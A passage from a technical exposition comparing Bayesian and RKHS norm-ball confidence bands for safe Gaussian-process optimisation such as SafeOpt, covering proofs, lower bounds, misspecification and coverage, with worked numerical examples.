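B covers the interpolation error, as it did without noise. The factor R/√λ compares the real noise with the noise level assumed in the software, and the bound holds for any positive λ, even one that doesn't match the real noise. The log-determinant is twice the information gain from the inputs the algorithm has measured, and this gain is below the worst case γₜ if the algorithm stays in a small safe region. Requiring more confidence increases the last term but raises the multiplier only slightly. At an information gain of 10 with B = 2 and R² = λ, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the multiplier from 7.1 to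 7.9.

The multiplier of 7.1 compares with 5.5 for prior samples on a list of 1,000 inputs in round 10. The gap partly reflects coverage, because 7.1 covers every input in a continuous range, and the union bound for prior samples would reach the same value with a list of about 26 million inputs. The guarantee is also different, since it holds for the worst function in the ball and not just on average over a prior. But the multiplier depends directly on B, and would be 15.1 with B = 10.

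The inputs matter too. With a kernel of variance 1, λ = R² = 0.01, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the determinant form gives:

| Readings so far | Information gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Ten at the same input | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| Ten, many length scales apart | 23.1 | 9.2 |

For ten scattered readings, the crude bound for worst-case noise is tighter, at 6.1. The determinant form becomes tighter once new readings add little information to earlier ones, as when an algorithm explores a limited region for a long time.

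Even a multiplier of 5.3 on σ(x) certifies few gains at the start of a run. With the squared-exponential kernel and h = 0, the interval μ(x) ± Bσ(x) certified every gain within 0.47 length scales of the starting gain after an exact reading of 1. After a noisy reading of 1, with the values used in the table, the band certifies only those within 0.16. Much of the loss occurs because the noise term multiplies all of σ(x), although a short way from the starting gain most of σ(x) is interpolation uncertainty, for which B is enough. The engineer chose the starting gain in advance, so for the first step we can bound the noise in its one reading directly and add the interpolation error separately. This certifies gains within 0.36 length scales at the same confidence.

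### A proof that bets on the noise

The log-determinant comes from the *method of mixtures*, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári applied to linear regression in 2011. The method is easiest to follow as a gambling argument.

1. Pick any function g before the run and treat it as a betting strategy. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the noise in each round, with g(xᵢ) setting the direction and size of the bet. After t rounds the wealth is exp(Σᵢ [g(xᵢ)εᵢ/R − g(xᵢ)²/2]). The algorithm has already chosen xᵢ when the noise εᵢ arrives, so the sub-Gaussian condition ensures that no round increases the expected wealth.
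2. Nobody knows in advance which g will pay off, so spread the initial stake over all of them, in the proportions of a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel k/λ. Completing the square in the resulting integral gives the total wealth as det(I + K/λ)^(−1/2) exp(Q/2R²), where Q = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε.
3. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative wealth that starts at 1 and never grows on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, Q ≤ R²[ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)] in every round.
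4. A last use of Cauchy–Schwarz shows that the noise part of the error, Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ, is at most σ(x)√(Q/λ) in size at every x. Adding Bσ(x) for the interpolation part gives the determinant form.

The first three steps of the proof use the Gaussian process to divide a stake among bets on the noise. The safety function f enters only in the last step, through its norm. The functions g have infinite RKHS norm with probability one, but this does not affect the proof, which uses only their values at the measured inputs. Any other distribution over g would give a valid inequality. The Gaussian is convenient because the integral has a closed form and the result uses the posterior standard deviation that the software already computes.

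The argument also explains why the bound includes the information gain when inputs are chosen adaptively. A gambler who knew the right bet beforehand could put the whole stake on it, and the bound would contain only the confidence term. Spreading the stake over many bets multiplies the wealth by det(I + K/λ)^(−1/2), which is about 1/22,000 at an information gain of 10, and the bound must be wider to compensate. Because the stake is spread, the third step controls the noise at all inputs and in all rounds through a single event, so no union bound is needed.

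### What SafeOpt's theorem guarantees

Sui and colleagues built the 2015 safety theorem for SafeOpt on the band of Srinivas and colleagues. As Fiedler and colleagues recount it, the user must supply a valid norm bound B, a valid limit on the slope of f, a bound on the noise and at least one input that is really safe. For each f that meets these conditions,

P(f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t) ≥ 1 − δ,

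and with the same probability the algorithm converges to the best input that it can reach safely. The probability ranges over the noise alone, so the bound holds even for the worst function in the ball.

A guarantee that holds for every function in the RKHS ball repairs the weakness of the Bayesian guarantee for a single machine. If an engineer restarts the algorithm from scratch with fresh, independent noise, the runs are independent for a fixed f, so the probability of three bad runs in a row is at most 0.05³. Under the prior-sample assumption, that figure could be too low by a factor of 400.

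The theorem guarantees nothing for functions outside the ball, but its determinant form lets us work out how quickly the protection weakens. Suppose the engineer enters B = 2, with R² = λ and δ = 0.05, and the run continues until the information gain reaches 10. If the true norm is 2.1, the proof still bounds the band's failure probability at 8 per cent. The bound rises to 56 per cent at a norm of 2.5, and above 2.63 the proof gives no bound. Underestimating the norm by a quarter therefore voids the guarantee, and the algorithm's output may not reveal the error.

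The theorem also does not cover a run with a different multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a heuristic in place of the theoretical value. With R² = λ and δ = 0.05, the determinant form exceeds 2.4 even for the zero function, so the popular constant β = 2 is below this value for every function in the RKHS. Fiedler and colleagues' own variant, Real-β-SafeOpt, uses a computable bound of this kind.

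### The price of choosing inputs from the data

The multiplier grows like the square root of the information gain, and how fast the information gain grows with the number of readings n depends on the kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, it grows like a power of ln n. For a Matérn kernel, it can grow like n^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, with ν = 3/2, going from 10 to 1,000 readings increases the information-gain part of the multiplier by a factor of about 1.8 if the engineer tunes one gain (d = 1) and about 3.7 if the engineer tunes four (d = 4).

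Meanwhile the posterior standard deviation shrinks. Its average over the inputs tried is at most of order √(γₙ/n), so the average half-width of the band is at most of order γₙ/√n. This bound falls towards zero only if ν > d/2. For the four-gain cart, ν = 3/2 and d/2 = 2, so the theory does not guarantee that the band narrows, however long the run. Vakili and colleagues point out the same condition for regret.

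A fixed design would avoid this growth. If the engineer chose the inputs in advance and applied the union bound to 1,000 candidate inputs and all rounds, the multiplier with B = 2 would be 7.6 in round 10, slightly more than the 7.1 for adaptive inputs. By round 1,000 it would be 9.1, compared with 16.4 for the determinant form at an information gain of 100. Adaptive inputs may therefore need no larger a multiplier in a short tuning run, but a much larger one in a long run.

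Vakili and colleagues asked whether the information gain term is necessary or an artefact of the proofs. They expected that a better proof could replace it with a term that depends on the input dimension and only logarithmically on n, but later evidence is against this.

*A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (Lattimore, 2023) settled a version of the question in which readings arrive continuously. Lattimore steers one coordinate of the inputs so that the data look the same whether the true function is zero or has slope 1 along that coordinate. Each possibility keeps a probability of one half however long the experiment runs, so no estimate of the slope is better than guessing ½. The calculated standard deviation keeps shrinking anyway, and in suitable cases the squared error relative to the calculated variance grows in proportion to the log-determinant.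 Lattimore did not prove this for separate readings but did simulate them. In 1,000 runs of 100,000 readings each, with a true slope of 0, the estimates clustered around 1.

Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, supplied the missing proof in November 2026. Their inputs have two coordinates, a between −1 and 1 and b between 0 and 2π. The kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in a and a periodic Sobolev kernel in b, and the true function is −Ba, which has norm B. The second coordinate follows a fixed timetable, passing 20 times through a set of equally spaced points. The first is a running combination of the past noise, clipped to its range. For large enough n, with probability at least 6/11, the error at the point (1, 0) exceeds a constant times

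B + (R/√λ)√γₙ

posterior standard deviations. This matches the known upper bound up to a constant factor, so no multiplier that is valid for every kernel and every way of choosing inputs can avoid the square root of the information gain.

The result does not rule out narrower bands in practice. Hu and Simchi-Levi state that the question is open for a Matérn or squared-exponential kernel on its own. Their construction also recovers the noise by subtracting the true function f from each reading, so whoever chooses the inputs must already know f. A safe-exploration algorithm does not know f, and nobody has shown that its choices would require similarly wide bands. A proof specific to SafeOpt's selection rule might justify a smaller multiplier. The result also describes only growth rates, with an unspecified constant, so it does not show that the 7.1 in the earlier example is necessary.

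Wide bands can worsen an algorithm's regret as well as make it more cautious. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism*, prove that, for Matérn kernels, always trying the point with the largest upper bound cannot achieve the best possible regret rate if the product of λ and the squared multiplier grows like a power of the number of rounds.

One way to avoid the problem is to remove the adaptivity. Vakili and colleagues describe algorithms that fix a batch of inputs before measuring any of them, then compute the next band from that batch alone. This makes the fixed-design multiplier valid again. An engineer could do the same inside the current safe set, dividing δ among the batches and keeping every input that an earlier band had certified. The new band would ignore all readings from before the batch, and the safe set could expand only when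 a batch ended. These limitations may be acceptable for a long run on a rig where each trial takes 30 seconds, but an engineer with only 20 trials would gain little from this approach.

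## Using each guarantee on the other kind of function

An algorithm computes the same μ(x) and σ(x) whichever assumption its user makes, so an engineer can easily apply a multiplier proved for one kind of function to the other kind. Exact readings show most clearly what then happens. Just before trial t, with the input xₜ already chosen, express the gap between the coming value and its prediction in posterior standard deviations:

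zₜ = (f(xₜ) − μ(xₜ)) / σ(xₜ).

Call this number the surprise. For a prior sample, the surprises are independent standard normal variables, even if the algorithm picks each input from earlier readings. They are also the numbers z that software turns into a sample with v = Lz, so the smallest RKHS norm that fits n exact values is √(z₁² + … + zₙ²). A function of norm B therefore satisfies

z₁² + … + zₙ² ≤ B²

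for every n. A prior sample brings a fresh surprise, typically of size about 1, at every new input. A function in the ball has a fixed budget for all its surprises together, but it can spend the whole budget on one trial.

### A ball function under a Bayesian band

The dip used in the proof for exact readings is such a function. It has norm B, is zero at every measured input, and equals −Bσ(x) at x. If f is this dip, the posterior mean is zero everywhere and the band at x runs from −βσ(x) to βσ(x), so f(x) lies below the band when β < B.

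Suppose the threshold is h = −1, σ(x) = 0.3, β = 2 and B = 5. The lower edge of the band is −0.6, so the algorithm is allowed to try x, but f(x) is −1.5 and the trial is unsafe. With the squared-exponential kernel, a single reading 0.31 length scales from x produces this σ(x). The function looks quite ordinary, with one hill about 2.6 high, one valley about 3.5 deep, and the starting gain on the slope between them.

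We can build f for a particular deterministic algorithm before seeing any data. If every observation is zero, the algorithm always makes the same choices, so we can simulate it in advance, stop at an input it is about to try, and build f for that input. The norm-ball guarantee covers such cases. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* notes that its confidence lemma makes no probabilistic assumption about the function, so an adversary could choose it within the norm bound.

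With exact readings, a band with multiplier β contains every function of RKHS norm at most β, even if the multiplier was derived for prior samples. In the guarantee that Srinivas and colleagues prove, the multiplier for 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.05 is 4.6 in round 1 and passes 5 in round 3, so from round 3 on the band contains every function of norm at most 5. The multiplier would not reach 10 until about round 400 million.

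The bound on the RKHS norm also limits how often a Bayesian band can fail. A function of norm 5 can fall outside a two-standard-deviation band at no more than six of the inputs tried, because each miss accounts for more than 4 of the squared norm, so seven would need more than 28 and the function has only 25. That is reassuring for someone who wants good predictions on average, but in a safety problem a single miss may wreck the rig.

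Kanagawa and colleagues warn that the interval is not well calibrated unless f is a prior sample, and they advise choosing the kernel from the observed values, for instance by maximum likelihood. In the counterexample, this makes the interval worse. With exact readings y, maximum likelihood multiplies the prior variance by yᵀK⁻¹y/n, which is zero when every reading is zero, so the interval would shrink to zero width just before the accident.

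### Why probability zero is no protection

The prior gives the whole RKHS probability zero, because the squared coefficients of a prior sample have an infinite sum. But the prior also gives probability zero to each individual function, including the one it produces, so a probability of zero does not show that the counterexample is impossible for someone who believes the prior.

A draw from the prior lies in the RKHS with probability zero, but a particular machine's safety function may still lie there. If it does, the Bayesian theorem gives no guarantee for that machine.

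The failure depends only on the readings and on f(x), not on the fine detail that separates samples from RKHS functions, so any sample close enough to f would pass the same safety test and cause the same accident. Such samples exist, and *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) calculates how many posterior draws are needed for at least one to lie within a chosen distance of the unknown function everywhere. Under the prior, given the readings in the example, the probability that x is unsafe is about 1 in 2,300, and the probability of a value as low as −1.5 is about 1 in 3.5 million. Although the accident is rare under the prior, it is certain on the machine with this f.

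The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) recommends non-Bayesian bounds for applications that need robust safety guarantees in probability. The counterexample supports that advice, provided the engineer can justify a value of B.

### A prior sample under a norm-ball band

A guarantee that assumes an RKHS norm bound B does not cover a prior sample, because the sample violates the bound for every B. The smallest squared norm consistent with 150 exact values of the sample has a chi-squared distribution with 150 degrees of freedom. It exceeds 100, which rules out B = 10, with probability above 99.9 per cent.

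The norm-ball band can still contain a prior sample. Both theorems use bands with the same centre and the same σ(x), so the wider band contains the narrower one. Suppose the list of inputs is finite and the noise is normal with the variance λ that the software assumes. If the norm-ball multiplier is at least as large as the Bayesian one in every round, the norm-ball band contains a prior sample at all inputs and in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee follows from the Bayesian theorem and depends only on the size of the norm-ball multiplier, not on the proof that produced it.

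For normal noise, *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) states the norm-ball multiplier as B + √(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ)), where γ is the information gain. With B = 2, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 inputs, the comparison looks like this:

| Round | Information gain so far | Bayesian multiplier | Norm-ball multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.56 | 4.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.48 | 7.10 |

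The condition holds comfortably in round 10 and narrowly fails in round 1. The failure has little practical importance because it comes from the loose tail bound in the Bayesian proof. With the exact normal tail, the probability that a sample leaves the narrower band anywhere on the list in round 1 is below 0.9 per cent. A SafeOpt-type algorithm also makes its first trial at an input the engineer already knows to be safe. Raising B to 2.12 would satisfy the condition in round 1.

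The norm-ball band can become too narrow in later rounds if the algorithm gains information too slowly. Suppose λ = 0.01, the kernel has variance 1, and the algorithm measures the same input repeatedly. The information gain then grows only logarithmically. The norm-ball multiplier is larger than the Bayesian one from round 2 to round 16, but smaller from round 17 on. An algorithm that spreads its trials out gains information faster and keeps the norm-ball band wide enough for longer. The engineer can compare the two multipliers during the run, since both can be computed from the inputs tried so far.

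With exact readings, the norm-ball multiplier stays at B, so it no longer grows to cover a prior sample. For a prior sample and B = 2, each trial has a 2.3 per cent chance of a value below the band, and the chance of at least one such value is 37 per cent in 20 trials and 90 per cent in 100. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) describes the same contrast in its study of regret without noise. A valid Bayesian multiplier has to grow like √(ln T) over T rounds, and so does the resulting regret bound, whereas the worst-case bound for RKHS functions stays constant for sufficiently smooth kernels. The paper calls this counterintuitive because with noise the Bayesian regret is often the smaller of the two. The multipliers differ because the surprises from a prior sample are standard normal variables, and the largest of T such variables keeps growing with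 T, while no surprise from a function in the norm ball can exceed B.

An engineer who enters B = 2 for a prior sample has made a false assumption about f, but with noisy readings may still never see a value outside the band. However, anything else the engineer derives from B has no guarantee. With a squared-exponential kernel, for example, B = 2 would limit the slope to 2/ℓ in magnitude, but a prior sample exceeds that limit at any given input with probability 4.6 per cent.

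### A larger space where the norm is finite

A more principled fix is to use an RKHS that contains the samples, where one exists. *Regret Bounds for Noise-Free Kernel-Based Bandits* (2020) does this with rougher Matérn kernels to apply results about RKHS functions to prior samples.

The norm in the larger space is random but finite, so the engineer can take B as one of its quantiles. If the new kernel has the same eigenfunctions as the old one but larger eigenvalues γᵢ in place of λᵢ, a sample's squared norm in the new space is

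Σᵢ (λᵢ/γᵢ) Zᵢ²,

a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables with mean Σᵢ λᵢ/γᵢ. Choose B so that the norm exceeds it with probability at most δ₁, then run the norm-ball band for the new kernel with failure probability δ₂. The band fails on a prior sample with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂.

Samples from a Gaussian process with the periodic Sobolev kernel of order 2, for example, lie in the RKHS of the order-1 kernel, which is the order-2 kernel's powered RKHS with θ = ½. The squared norm there has mean 4.3, and the norm stays below 3.28 for 97.5 per cent of samples, so a modest B covers them. However, the rougher kernel gives a larger σ(x). After ten evenly spaced readings with noise variance 0.01, the posterior standard deviation halfway between two readings is 0.16 under the original kernel and 1.0 under the rougher one. With a total failure probability of 5 per cent, the repaired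 band extends 11.2 either side of the mean, compared with 0.86 for the Bayesian band for 1,000 inputs.

A half-width of 11.2 is useless, because the norm bound alone already implies |f(x)| ≤ 6.8 before any measurement. With exact readings, the noise term disappears and the half-width falls to 3.0 at the same overall confidence. But the gap between the methods then widens as data arrive, because σ(x) shrinks much more slowly for the rougher kernel. Using a space closer to the original makes σ(x) smaller but B larger. The mean squared norm is 12.2 at θ = 0.7 and infinite at θ = ¾. For the four-gain cart with ν = 3/2, no larger RKHS contains the samples, so this repair is impossible.

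*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also treats the norm as random, but keeps the function in the original RKHS. Its algorithm generates random RKHS functions and uses a sampling method to choose a bound Bₜ that, with high probability, over-estimates the true norm in all rounds simultaneously. The paper then combines that probability with the usual one over the noise. Assigning probabilities to the norm requires a distribution over functions, which the paper acknowledges puts it essentially in the Bayesian setting. The bound's reliability depends on how well the generated functions represent the machine's safety function.

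### Functions close to the ball

An engineer can also keep the original kernel instead of enlarging the space, and assume only that f is close to a function in the ball. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that some g with ‖g‖ₖ ≤ B is within ε of f at every input. The function f can have a much larger norm or lie outside the RKHS.

Each reading of f is then a reading of g with an extra error mᵢ between −ε and ε. These errors need not average out, so the noise argument does not cover them. They shift the posterior mean at x by Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ. Since λ Σᵢ wᵢ² ≤ σ²(x), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the shift after n readings to ε√n σ(x)/√λ. With β as the ordinary norm-ball multiplier, the band

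μ(x) ± (β + ε√n/√λ) σ(x)

contains g with probability at least 1 − δ. Bogunovic and Krause need no more than this for regret, but the safety of a trial depends on f. The engineer must subtract another ε from the lower edge before comparing it with h.

The added term grows with √n, but at an input measured n times, σ(x) is at most √(λ/n), so the band there widens by at most ε on each side. It can widen by more at inputs away from the data. If λ = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and σ(x) = 0.3, a hundred readings elsewhere widen the band at x by 0.3 on each side.

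Prior samples fit this description well. If we cut off the series of the earlier order-2 periodic samples after frequency 10, the part we keep has 21 terms, and its norm is below 6 for about 98 per cent of samples. The discarded part stays within 0.1 of zero everywhere for more than 99 per cent of samples. With B = 6, ε = 0.1 and 2 per cent allowed for the noise, the total failure probability is below 5 per cent. The three methods compare as follows on the same ten readings.

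| Band for a prior sample | Multiplier | σ(x) between readings | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 1,000 inputs | 5.5 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Norm-ball in the larger RKHS, B = 3.28 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 11.2 |
| Close to the original ball, B = 6, ε = 0.1 | 16.0 | 0.16 | 2.6 |

The last band is three times as wide as the Bayesian one, but its guarantee is stronger. It holds with probability 98 per cent over the noise for every function within 0.1 of the ball, so an engineer can restart the same machine without repeating a hidden failure, as long as the machine's function is in that set. The prior is used only to suggest that most functions are. This fix also works with four gains because the usual kernels are universal, though it may need a large B.

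The band is valid only if both B and ε are valid, and ε cannot be determined from data. Bogunovic and Krause give the example of a reward function that is zero except at one isolated point, which no sampling algorithm will find. If the spike were instead a dip in a safety function, that point would be an unsafe input that no data would reveal.

Bogunovic and Krause give an algorithm that does not require ε, and its regret bound matches the one for known ε up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm uses ordinary confidence bands, which may be invalid, so it may discard the best input, but the proof shows that it keeps a nearly best one. This argument does not carry over to safety, because an invalid band can certify an unsafe input on the next trial.

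### The prior as a working model

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, use a Gaussian process prior without assuming that it generated f. For each candidate function, they divide the prior density by the posterior density. Densities are awkward for whole functions, but this ratio is well defined because it equals the average likelihood of the readings over all prior samples, divided by their likelihood under the candidate.

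At the true f this ratio is the gambler's wealth from the norm-ball proof in another form, so whatever the prior, it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Keeping the candidates whose ratio is below 1/δ therefore gives a *confidence sequence*, a set for each round such that all of them contain f with probability at least 1 − δ. For normal noise and a zero-mean prior, a candidate f survives if

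Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/λ < yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y + ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ).

The first term on the right is large when the readings are unlikely under the prior, so the set widens when the prior is poor, unlike the posterior standard deviation. With a kernel of variance 1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a single reading of 2 gives an interval of ±0.38 around the reading. A reading of 10, which is extremely unlikely under the prior, gives ±1.05. Two posterior standard deviations are 0.20 in both cases.

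However, the condition involves f only at the measured inputs, so it does not constrain f at untested ones. Neiswanger and Ramdas state that the user must also specify a class of functions containing f, for instance by bounding the RKHS norm or the slope. With a slope limit L, the reading of 2 guarantees f ≥ 1.62 − Lr at distance r from the measured input. With a norm limit, the engineer must again choose B. The method removes the need for a correct prior, but an algorithm that certifies untested inputs still needs a structural assumption about f.

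In their computations, Neiswanger and Ramdas specify the class indirectly, through a second prior whose variance is 1 + γ times as large. Here γ is a tuning parameter, not the information gain. This acts as a soft penalty on the RKHS norm. With γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the interval at any input before the first reading is about ±25 prior standard deviations. They derive the guarantee against arbitrary priors at γ = 0, where the set admits arbitrarily irregular functions, so a positive γ narrows the bands but loses some of that robustness.

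In one test, the function was drawn from a squared-exponential prior with length scale 1, but the software assumed a length scale of 3. After three readings, the standard 95 per cent band failed to contain the function, and further readings never corrected it. The confidence sequence began very wide and narrowed around the function as readings accumulated. When the assumed prior was right, an optimiser using the confidence sequence still found the minimum, but later than one using the standard band.

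The method also requires the noise to be normal with the assumed variance, although the algorithm may choose inputs based on past data. When Neiswanger and Ramdas made the real noise twice as large as assumed, the confidence sequence began to fail. They report promising results from raising the ratio to the power 0.75, which at δ = 0.05 is equivalent to setting δ = 0.018. This adds 2.0 to the right-hand side of the condition no matter how long the run lasts, so it is a small margin for an engineer who does not know the sensor's noise.

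## How often Bayesian bands contain a fixed function as data accumulate

A confidence sequence guards against a wrong prior by widening the band. Statisticians have also asked whether the ordinary Bayesian band is good enough without widening. They judge it by its *coverage*, which is how often a 95 per cent interval would contain the true value if f stayed fixed and all the measurements were repeated with fresh noise. Coverage averaged over functions drawn from the prior is exactly 95 per cent at every sample size, provided the noise model is right. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes this average from the coverage at one fixed parameter, which is what matters to an engineer with one machine.

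The theorems on this question concern three kinds of region: an interval for f(x) at one input, a band over all inputs, and a *ball in mean square*, which contains every function g with ∫(g − μ)² ≤ r² for some radius r. The ball is little help in showing safety, because a function in it can still dip far below μ over a narrow range of inputs. A safety argument requires an interval at each input the algorithm tries, or a band over all inputs.

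### One coefficient at a time

Most of the theorems use the *sequence model*. Write f = Σᵢ fᵢφᵢ in the kernel's eigenfunctions, and suppose we get one noisy reading of each coefficient:

Yᵢ = fᵢ + Zᵢ/√n,

where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. This idealises n readings with noise variance 1, spread evenly over the inputs. A reading with noise variance 0.01 counts as 100 of them.

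Under the prior, fᵢ is normal with mean 0 and variance λᵢ. The posterior mean of fᵢ is Yᵢ multiplied by nλᵢ/(1 + nλᵢ), which pulls it towards zero. For a fixed f, three quantities matter:

- bias (the average error of the posterior mean): −fᵢ/(1 + nλᵢ)
- sampling variance (its variance over repeated noise): nλᵢ²/(1 + nλᵢ)²
- posterior variance: λᵢ/(1 + nλᵢ)

The posterior variance exceeds the sampling variance by λᵢ/(1 + nλᵢ)², which is the squared bias averaged over the prior, since fᵢ² has prior mean λᵢ. The Bayesian interval is therefore only wide enough to account for the bias of a typical prior sample, however large the actual function's bias is.

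When nλᵢ is large, the bias is negligible and the coverage is close to 95 per cent. When nλᵢ is small, the estimate stays near zero whatever the data, so the interval almost always contains fᵢ if |fᵢ| < 1.96√λᵢ and almost never does otherwise. At the crossover, nλᵢ = 1, the coverage is as follows.

| True coefficient, in prior standard deviations | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% |
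| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

### From coefficients to intervals

We add up the coefficients to get the interval for f(x). For example, the periodic Sobolev kernel of order 2 has eigenvalue m⁻⁴ at frequency m, and its samples are as smooth as those of a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and one input. For large n, the posterior variance at every x is about 2.22 n^(−3/4). Three quarters of this is sampling variance, and the rest is the allowance for bias. If f is so smooth that the bias is negligible, the 95 per cent interval is wider than necessary and contains f(x) 97.6 per cent of the time.

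For a function of RKHS norm B, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the bias at x to B/2 posterior standard deviations. For every sample size n, some function with norm at most B reaches this limit. The lowest coverage over all such functions therefore levels off as data accumulate.

| B | Lowest coverage of a 95% interval at one input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.02% |

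The worst function changes with n, because its dip must be narrow enough that the current data miss it. For any fixed function in the RKHS, the bias eventually becomes negligible and the coverage rises to 97.6 per cent, but the engineer cannot tell how much data that takes without knowing more about f. A larger multiplier raises the coverage. With the value of 5.5 from the proof by Srinivas and colleagues, for 1,000 inputs in round 10, the lowest coverage at a single input is 99.97 per cent for B = 5 and 72 per cent for B = 10.

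Drawing the 95 per cent interval at every input does not give a band that contains the whole of f 95 per cent of the time. Even when the bias is negligible, noise can push μ too far from f at many separate places, and the number of these places grows like n^(1/4). By a standard formula for how often a random curve crosses a level, the band contains the whole of f about 40 per cent of the time at n = 10,000 and almost never at n = 100 million. Any band whose half-width is a constant multiple of the posterior standard deviation eventually fails in this way, including those with the commonly used multipliers 2 and 3.

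### A corner that the ball contains and the interval misses

Suppose the safety function is f(x) = 10|x − ½| − 2.5 on [0, 1], a V with its lowest point at x = ½. This function does not look unusual under the order-2 prior, because its slope of 10 is below the prior's standard deviation for slopes, 11.4, and its coefficients shrink at the same rate as the prior's. At n = 10,000, which corresponds to 100 evenly spaced readings with noise variance 0.01, the 95 per cent ball in mean square contains f about 98 per cent of the time.

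The 95 per cent interval at x = ½ contains f(½) in only 31 per cent of repetitions. The posterior mean rounds off the corner, so it overestimates the lowest value of f by 0.11 on average, or 2.4 posterior standard deviations. With β = 3, the lower bound lies above f(½) in 24 per cent of repetitions, whereas the prior implies 0.13 per cent. If the safety threshold fell between f(½) and the lower bound, the algorithm would certify an unsafe input.

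The ball and the interval give different results because of the signs of the coefficient errors. At the corner of the V, the errors all have the same sign and add up. In a prior sample the signs are random, so the errors largely cancel, and the posterior variance relies on that cancellation. At x = ¼, where the bias for the V is zero, coverage is 97.6 per cent. Coverage at the corner falls as data accumulate, because the bias there shrinks like n^(−1/4), more slowly than the posterior standard deviation, which shrinks like n^(−3/8). At n = 1,000,000, coverage there is down to 0.4 per cent.

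*Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors* (Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2011) gives the general result. Its prior has λᵢ = i^(−1−2α), so the samples have every Sobolev order below α and the RKHS has order α + ½. With one input, α corresponds to the Matérn kernel's ν. If f is known only to have Sobolev order β, the coverage of 95 per cent regions tends to the following values as n grows.

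| Order β of f | Ball in mean square | Interval at one input |
|---|---|---|
| Above α + ½ | 100% | Between 95% and 100% |
| α + ½, the order of the RKHS | 100% | Between 95% and 100% for each fixed f, but not for all f at once |
| Between α and α + ½ | 100% | 0 for some f |
| α | 100% for each fixed f, but not for all f at once | 0 for some f |
| Below α | 0 for some f | 0 for some f |

The ball's coverage reaches 100 per cent because nearly all the posterior probability lies close to the surface of a sphere around μ, and the true function usually lies well inside that sphere. The theorem on intervals covers quantities whose weights on the coefficients have a regular size. If the basis consists of cosines on an interval, the value of f at an endpoint is such a quantity. At other points, the weights are regular only on average.

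The cut-off for intervals falls exactly at the prior's own RKHS, so an engineer who wants reliable 95 per cent intervals for a fixed function should choose a prior whose samples are at least half an order rougher than the function. Knapik and colleagues illustrate this with a function of order 1 observed only through its integral. At n = 10⁸, the prior with α = ½ captured a bump in the function that the prior with α = 1 missed. With α = 5, the band was in the wrong place and so narrow that it looked like a single curve.

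They also show that increasing the prior's amplitude fast enough as n grows restores coverage when the prior is too smooth. However, the right rate depends on β, which the engineer does not know.

### Good estimates with poor intervals

Van der Vaart and van Zanten proved in 2011 that if a function is exactly as smooth as the prior's samples, the posterior mean converges to it at the best rate any method can achieve. This holds even though the posterior mean always lies in the RKHS, whose functions are at least d/2 orders smoother than the true function, where d is the number of inputs. For a Matérn kernel, the root-mean-square error after n observations falls like n^(−ν/(2ν+d)). With ν = 3/2, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data when the engineer tunes one gain and about 25 times as much when tuning four.

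Kanagawa and colleagues explain why there is no contradiction. Fischer and Steinwart proved in 2020 that kernel ridge regression reaches the same optimal rate even when f lies outside the RKHS, provided the penalty is the noise variance divided by n, the value at which the regression estimate equals the posterior mean. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues had already made the connection in *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018), using an older theorem on kernel ridge regression.

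The penalty weakens as data accumulate, so the estimate's norm can keep growing as the estimate approaches f. For the V, whose own norm is infinite, the posterior mean averaged over the noise has norm 2.9 at n = 10,000 and 9.2 at n = 100 million.

This argument does not establish coverage, because a convergence rate ignores constant factors, and a bias of four posterior standard deviations gives much lower coverage than a bias of one. The rate also measures error averaged over all inputs, which a narrow corner barely affects. Knapik and colleagues find that the prior with α = β is best for estimating the whole function, and the prior with α = β − ½ is best for estimating its value at one input. With α = β, the estimate converges as fast as possible in mean square, but the coverage of the interval at the worst input can tend to zero.

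### Failure for almost every prior sample

Two older results look more alarming because they concern functions drawn from the analyst's own prior. Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, studied readings at equally spaced inputs and measured the error in a family of norms. The coverage of various 95 per cent regions tends to be above 95 per cent, but for almost every function drawn from the prior, it falls below any positive level, however small, at infinitely many sample sizes. Knapik and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as zero coverage.

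Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters*, made the mechanism explicit for balls in mean square. Let T be the squared distance ∫(f − μ)². Under the posterior, T has mean Cₙ and variance Dₙ. For a fixed f, its average over the noise is

Cₙ + √Fₙ Uₙ(f),

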